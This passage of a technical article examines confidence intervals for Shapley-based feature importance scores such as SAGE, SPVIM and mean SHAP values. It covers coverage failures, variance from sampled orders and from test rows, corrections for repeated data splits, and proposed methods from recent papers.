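The learning algorithm is the right target for someone who wants to know what would happen if they refitted the model on new training data. The population relationship is the importance a feature would have for the best possible predictor, so it doesn't depend on any fitted model. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen call the difference between this importance and the feature's importance in the fitted model "model error." It comes partly from the limits of the method, such as a linear model's inability to fit a curve, and partly from the finite training sample.

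A confidence interval can be accurate for the test-set score but rarely contain the population value. In the earlier example with f = 2x1 + x2 and 400 test rows, x1's score had a standard error of 0.01 after 100 orders on the whole test set, but it typically differed from the population value of 4 by 0.3, so the interval contains 4 only about 5% of the time. With one row per order, the interval's coverage of the population value is accurate at first, but after 10,000 orders the interval contains 4 only about 31% of the time.

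### Ten orders and the narrowest target

Even for a fixed model on a fixed test set, the normal approximation can fail when m is small. In the three-feature game, feature 1 contributes 4 in half of the orders and 8 in the other half, so its exact score is 6. Suppose 8 comes up twice in ten sampled orders. The estimate is then 4.8 and the standard error, computed as in xplainfi, is 0.51, so the interval runs from 3.81 to 5.79 and misses 6. The interval misses 6 whenever 8 comes up fewer than three times or more than seven times, which has a probability of 112/1,024. The nominal 95% interval therefore covers the exact score only 89% of the time.

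The table compares this with the 20-feature game from the section on early stopping, where feature 1 contributes 0 in one of every 20 orders and 10 in the rest.

| Orders | Three-feature game | 20-feature game |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 40% |
| 20 | 96% | 64% |
| 100 | 94% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 94% |

Two problems cause the shortfall. The first is that the standard error is itself estimated from ten numbers. The usual remedy is to divide by m − 1 in the variance and replace 1.96 with the Student's t value, which is 2.26 for ten observations. In the three-feature game this raises coverage after ten orders to 98%, but only because the interval for a sample with two 8s now reaches 6.006. Reversed pairs need a larger multiplier, 2.78, because ten orders give only five independent observations.

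The second problem is that a small sample may contain none of the rare orders that matter, as often happens in the 20-feature game. Using the t distribution doesn't fix this, because multiplying an estimated standard error of zero by a larger number still gives zero.

These figures are for one feature at a time. In a chart of 50 features with valid 95% intervals, 2.5 intervals will still miss the true value on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% failure probability among all 50 intervals, which makes them about 68% wider.

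### Adding the variation between test rows

A confidence interval for a fixed model's feature importance in the population has to account for the test rows being a random sample. SAGE splits into one small game per row, so each row has its own score, and the final score is their average. The standard error due to the test set is the standard deviation of the row scores divided by √n, where n is the number of test rows. The estimate plus or minus 1.96 of these standard errors is a Wald interval.

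According to Burk and colleagues, the Python package fippy can calculate Wald intervals of this kind from the losses on individual test rows. The intervals require a performance measure that is an average over rows, such as squared error. Burk and colleagues give no coverage figures for them.

A Wald interval also has to account for the orders. If each row gets its own random orders, the row scores vary partly because of the orders, and the standard error includes this automatically. If all the rows share the same m orders, as in xplainfi's design, the sampling error of the orders shifts every row together and the spread between rows doesn't show it. The two variances then have to be added:

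squared standard error = variance between row scores / n + variance between orders / m

The model f = x1·x2 shows what happens when one of the terms is missing. With independent standard normal features, 400 test rows and an outcome equal to the model's output, x1's population score is 0.5. The variance between row scores is 2, and the variance between orders is 0.25. These are the approximate coverages of the population score, if we treat the errors as normal and the variances as known:

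| Orders | Interval from orders only | Interval from rows only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 58% | 95% |
| 100 | 74% | 89% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 94% | 95% |

An interval based only on variation between orders becomes less reliable as more orders are sampled, because it narrows while the error from the test rows stays the same. A program that evaluates every order on all the rows can compute both error terms without further model evaluations if it keeps a running score for each row as well as for each order.

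### Repeating the training

Estimating feature importance for a learning algorithm requires fitting several models. The common approach is to split the data at random into training and test rows, fit the model, compute the scores, and repeat this J times. The spread of each feature's J scores then reflects variation in the training data, the test rows and the sampled feature orders.

The difficulty is that the splits share most of their rows, so the J scores are not independent. If we divide their variance s² by J, the interval shrinks toward zero as J grows, although the data have not changed. In 2003, Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed a correction for comparing learning algorithms:

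variance of the average = (1/J + n_test/n_train) × s²

With 15 splits that each use two thirds of the data for training, the variance factor is 1/15 + 1/2 = 0.567 instead of 1/15 = 0.067, which makes the interval 2.9 times as wide. The second term doesn't depend on the number of splits J, so extra splits can't narrow the interval below a certain width.

Burk and colleagues provide this correction in xplainfi and describe the resulting coverage as improved but still imperfect. The term n_test/n_train is a guess at how strongly the splits are correlated, and the method assumes that the scores are normally distributed. Others have tested the correction mainly on permutation feature importance, so Burk and colleagues consider its use for other methods experimental. They cite a 2023 study led by Christoph Molnar that recommends about 15 splits, and a 2025 study by Schulz-Kümpel and coauthors that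 recommends 25 splits with 90% of the rows used for training. The package prints a warning if a user asks for fewer than ten splits.

If each split has its own random orders, SAGE's sampling error is independent between splits, and averaging over 15 splits divides its variance by 15. But the correction multiplies this variance by 0.567, like the rest of s², which is 8.5 times too much. With very few orders per split, the interval will therefore be much wider than necessary, so it is better to sample each split until the error from the orders is small compared with the differences between splits.

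The interval also describes models trained on only part of the data. If an analyst splits the data 15 times to compute the interval and then reports the scores of a final model trained on all the rows, the interval doesn't describe that final model.

### Refitting for the population relationship

In *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, Williamson and Feng (2020) define the Shapley population variable importance measure (SPVIM), which measures how important each feature is in the population. The value of a coalition S is the best performance that any prediction function could reach using only the features in S, as measured by R², classification accuracy or one of several other measures. Adding features can't lower the best achievable performance, so exact SPVIM scores are never negative.

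The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a number of coalitions proportional to the number of rows n, with the probabilities that make Shapley values the solution of a weighted regression.
2. Fit a model to each distinct coalition's features.
3. Estimate each model's performance on rows it was not trained on, either with a single split or by rotating through several folds, which is called cross-fitting.
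4. Solve the regression, with the constraint that the scores add up to the total improvement.

With 2,000 rows, ten features and one draw per row, about 600 of the 2,000 sampled coalitions are distinct, so five-fold cross-fitting takes about 3,000 model fits. The R package vimp implements the method, and R Documentation's *sp_vim {vimp}* describes the same sequence of sampling, cross-fitting and least squares.

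Williamson and Feng split the error of the estimated scores into a part from the finite data and a part from the sampled coalitions. They prove that the remaining error is negligible in large samples and that the variances of the two parts add. The row and order variances above add in the same way, but here the first part also covers model fitting. They report good performance in simulations. On a task of predicting deaths in intensive care, different learning algorithms gave similar scores, as expected if the scores describe the population and not the algorithm.

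The guarantee requires each fitted model's error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4) as the number of rows n grows. This rate is enough because performance is nearly flat around its optimum. Suppose the best prediction is 2x1 + x2 and the fitted model has a coefficient of 2.1 for x1. Its SAGE score is then 3.99 instead of 4, so an error of 0.1 in the model causes an error of only 0.01 in the score. With 10,000 rows, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and its square is 0.01, which equals n^(−1/2), the rate of ordinary sampling error. If the model's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), its effect on the score eventually becomes negligible compared with sampling error.

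### When model error dominates

Whether real models meet this condition is in dispute. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) cites results suggesting that the errors of overparametrized neural networks typically shrink more slowly than n^(−1/(p+2)), and that random forests behave similarly. With 20 features, halving the error at the rate n^(−1/22) would take about four million times as much data, compared with 16 times as much at n^(−1/4). The true relationship may depend on only a few combinations of the features, which would help, but the paper still describes such models as unlikely to reach the required rate.

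The paper replaces the condition with weaker ones and derives a different error formula for SAGE. Call the excess risk of a model the amount by which its expected loss exceeds that of the best possible model. The error of feature j's score is then

Σ (over all S without j) weight of S × ( excess risk with S and j − excess risk with S ) + a term of order n^(−1/2)

where the weights are the usual Shapley weights. The intervals discussed so far for a fixed model describe only the last term. If the excess risks shrink more slowly than n^(−1/2), the first part dominates, and the interval narrows around the wrong value.

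If a model predicts 1.6x1 + x2 when the best prediction is 2x1 + x2, its score for x1 is 3.84, while the population relationship gives 4. With 400 test rows, the standard error is about 0.3, so the interval easily includes 4. With 40,000 rows it is about 0.03, so the interval runs from roughly 3.78 to 3.90 and excludes 4. Adding test rows estimates the model's score more precisely but makes the interval less likely to cover the population value.

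For marginal SAGE, but not conditional SAGE, the theorem also assumes that every combination of feature values has a probability density above some positive constant. The paper acknowledges that this is a strong assumption because it limits how closely the features can depend on each other.

The paper recommends reducing the model error by averaging the predictions of several models and computing the importance of the combined model once. The more common practice of averaging the scores of separate models leaves their average excess risk unchanged. For the importance score that refits the model without one feature, combining ten models whose outputs have a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the model error to 55% of its original size. Experiments with neural networks and random forests on 20 simulated features confirmed the advantage for SAGE as well. On health data from 46,382 participants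 in the UK Biobank, a combination of ten boosted-tree models explained 62% of the variance in body mass index, compared with 54% for a single model on average.

Averaging reduces the bias, but we can't tell from it how much remains. An interval for the population relationship therefore always needs an assumption about how good the model is. The data can support that assumption only indirectly, for example when several very different methods reach about the same loss.

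### Conditional SAGE with cross-fitting

In September 2026, Gnasso proposed an interval for conditional SAGE that needs only one fitted model. It uses a Wald standard error computed from the spread of the row scores, with two additions.

The first is cross-fitting. Conditional filling-in requires a model of how the features depend on each other. Gnasso uses a Gaussian copula, which keeps each feature's own distribution and describes the dependence with correlations. The method divides the rows into three folds and scores each row with a copula fitted to the other two folds, so that no row influences its own fill-ins.

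The second is a correction for the finite K. For each row and coalition, the method splits the 20 fill-ins into two groups of ten, averages the predictions in each group, and multiplies the two errors instead of squaring a single one:

estimated loss = (f(x) − average of group 1) × (f(x) − average of group 2)

The noise in the two averages is independent, so the product of the two noise terms averages out to zero. With 20 fill-ins and no correction, a score of 4 would come out at about 4.2 in Gnasso's main simulation, where the standard error was 0.28. That shift alone would lower the coverage of a 95% interval to about 89%, and coverage would fall further in a larger dataset with a smaller standard error.

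Unlike ordinary SAGE, Gnasso measures the loss against the model's own prediction f(X) instead of the outcome Y, so its scores divide up the variance of the predictions. For a model that predicts x1 when the outcome is unrelated noise, x1 scores 1 on this measure and −1 on SAGE.

The proof that the interval has correct coverage in large samples requires continuous features and a dependence model whose error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). In a simulation with 500 rows, five independent normal features and a linear model, coverage over 100 runs was between 91% and 96%. Coverage fell when the first two features were correlated. The table gives the results of 60 runs for each correlation. Its last column is a calculation explained below.

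| Correlation of x1 and x2 | Coverage for x1 | Coverage for x2 | Expected for x1 if rows share orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 90% | 94% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 78% | 89% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 68% | 75% |

Gnasso attributes the drop to near-collinearity, which makes the conditional distributions harder to estimate, and reports that more rows don't improve coverage. But the sampling of orders could explain the same pattern, because the standard error comes only from the spread between rows and the experiments used 30 orders. At a correlation of 0.9, x1 contributes 8.41 when it enters before x2 and 0.76 when it enters after. If the rows in each fold share 30 orders, a run uses 90 in total, and chance differences in how often x1 enters first give its score a standard error of about 0.40. The reported interval implies a standard error of only 0.29. Combining the two errors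 gives an expected coverage of 75%, close to the 73% that Gnasso measured.

This explanation also fits the other results. With independent features the order makes almost no difference, so coverage should be close to 95%. The error from the orders doesn't shrink when the dataset grows, so more rows wouldn't help. The explanation would not apply if every row had its own 30 orders, because the spread between rows would then include the error. Gnasso recommends at least as many orders as rows to make this error negligible, which would mean 500 orders here. Running the simulation again with that many would show which explanation is right.

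A wrong dependence model can also lower coverage. When Gnasso generated x1 and x2 with a kind of dependence that a Gaussian copula can't represent, coverage fell to 80% for x1 and 88% for x2.

Under squared error, the best prediction from the features in S is the average outcome given those features. By Williamson and Feng's definition, SPVIM therefore has the same population target as conditional SAGE when the model is optimal. This contradicts Gnasso, who describes SPVIM as closely tied to marginal filling-in and concludes that no earlier method provided valid inference for a conditional value function. The new method's advantage is that it doesn't refit the model for every coalition, but it requires a model of the features' dependence.

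### Averages of SHAP values

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) develops confidence intervals for the mean absolute or mean squared SHAP values that many analysts use as global importance scores. These intervals are for population quantities, because the paper defines SHAP values using the true average outcome for each combination of feature values, rather than a fitted model, and fills in absent features from their marginal distribution.

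Whitehouse and colleagues add two correction terms to the estimate obtained by computing SHAP values from a fitted model in place of the true average. They show that without these terms, errors in the model would affect the result in proportion to their size, not their square, so the model's error would have to shrink faster than n^(−1/2), which flexible methods can't achieve. One term corrects for errors in the estimated SHAP values and the other for errors in the outcome model, and together they cancel these direct effects. The final estimate averages over pairs of rows, because one row provides the features to explain and the other provides the fill-in values.

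This method works directly for squared SHAP values but not for absolute values, because the absolute value function has a sharp corner at zero. Whitehouse and colleagues replace the corner with a smooth curve that gets sharper as the sample grows. They prove that the resulting estimate is still approximately normal around the true mean absolute SHAP value.

One of the assumptions is more restrictive than it looks. The method uses the ratio of the density of feature combinations under independence to their actual density, and a certain average of this ratio must be finite. For two normally distributed features, this condition fails as soon as their correlation reaches 0.5. The proof then no longer applies, although the intervals might still work in practice. The condition fails because marginal filling-in creates combinations that almost never occur in the data, so the data provide very little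 information about the outcome there.

These intervals can't stand in for SAGE intervals, because average SHAP values don't measure effects on the loss.

### Zero importance and single observations

People often use an interval to check whether a feature matters at all, but the theory is weakest for this use. Population scores can't be negative, so a true score of zero lies at the edge of the possible values. Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026), in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, explain that the leading part of the estimation error, on which a normal interval relies, may vanish at zero. The remaining error is smaller and not normally distributed, so the usual interval can be wrong in either direction.

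One solution is to estimate the two performances on separate halves of the data, which gives a valid but conservative test. Morzywołek and colleagues, who study which patient characteristics change the effect of a medical treatment, instead test whether a feature's importance is zero for every patient. Their test uses a smoothed version of the whole importance function rather than a single average. Gnasso found that the ordinary Wald test worked acceptably in one simulation, wrongly declaring a useless feature important in 5% of 80 runs.

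Failing to reject a Shapley value of zero doesn't show that a feature is uninformative. Morzywołek and colleagues note that a feature highly correlated with many others will have a Shapley value near zero even if it predicts well alone, because all of them share the credit.

Intervals for single observations have a different purpose, and their width doesn't shrink to zero with more data. Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*, construct them for models that combine several kinds of data, or modalities, such as images and clinical records. Each modality is a player, and its Shapley value for one observation is its share of the reduction in loss on that observation. The method works like this:

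1. Split the data in half, and use the first half to train a separate model on every subset of modalities.
2. Compute the exact Shapley values for each observation in the second half.
3. Estimate how the upper and lower quantiles of these values depend on the observation's features, and use them as the interval for a new observation.

This is a form of conformal inference, which gives finite-sample coverage guarantees without assuming a particular distribution. Chandy and colleagues prove a lower bound on coverage that holds for particular groups of observations, not only on average. The bound is reduced by an amount that depends on how strongly the method smooths the quantiles. Training a model on every subset is feasible with a handful of modalities but not with 50 features.

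Such an interval reflects how much a modality's contribution varies between cases. In the example f = 2x1 + x2, the row scores of x1 have a standard deviation of 6 around their mean of 4. An interval for the score of a new row would need to span most of that variation even if we knew the mean exactly.

### Missing coverage studies

The only coverage figures for marginal SAGE here come from a comparison in Gnasso's paper, which applies the same Wald method to marginal and conditional scores. The marginal intervals covered their targets in 90% to 95% of runs. But the model was linear, and the order in which features enter a linear model makes almost no difference when missing features are filled in marginally, so the test leaves out the error that the variance between orders is supposed to measure. The test also used the model's own predictions as outcomes and had only 60 runs, so a measured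 coverage of 90% is compatible with a true coverage between about 80% and 95%.

A more informative study would use models with strong interactions, real outcomes with noise, and between five and fifteen features, few enough to compute the exact scores for each test set by enumeration. It would compare intervals based on orders, rows and both, using ordinary and reversed orders and several values of K. With a thousand runs per setting, the simulation error of a measured coverage near 95% would be about 0.7 percentage points.

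Intervals computed after early stopping also need testing. None of the simulations above stopped at a point that depended on the data, and the theory of width-based stopping applies only in the limit as the tolerance shrinks to zero. The same study could test these intervals with almost no extra computation by recording the interval when the stopping rule is first satisfied and again at the planned maximum.
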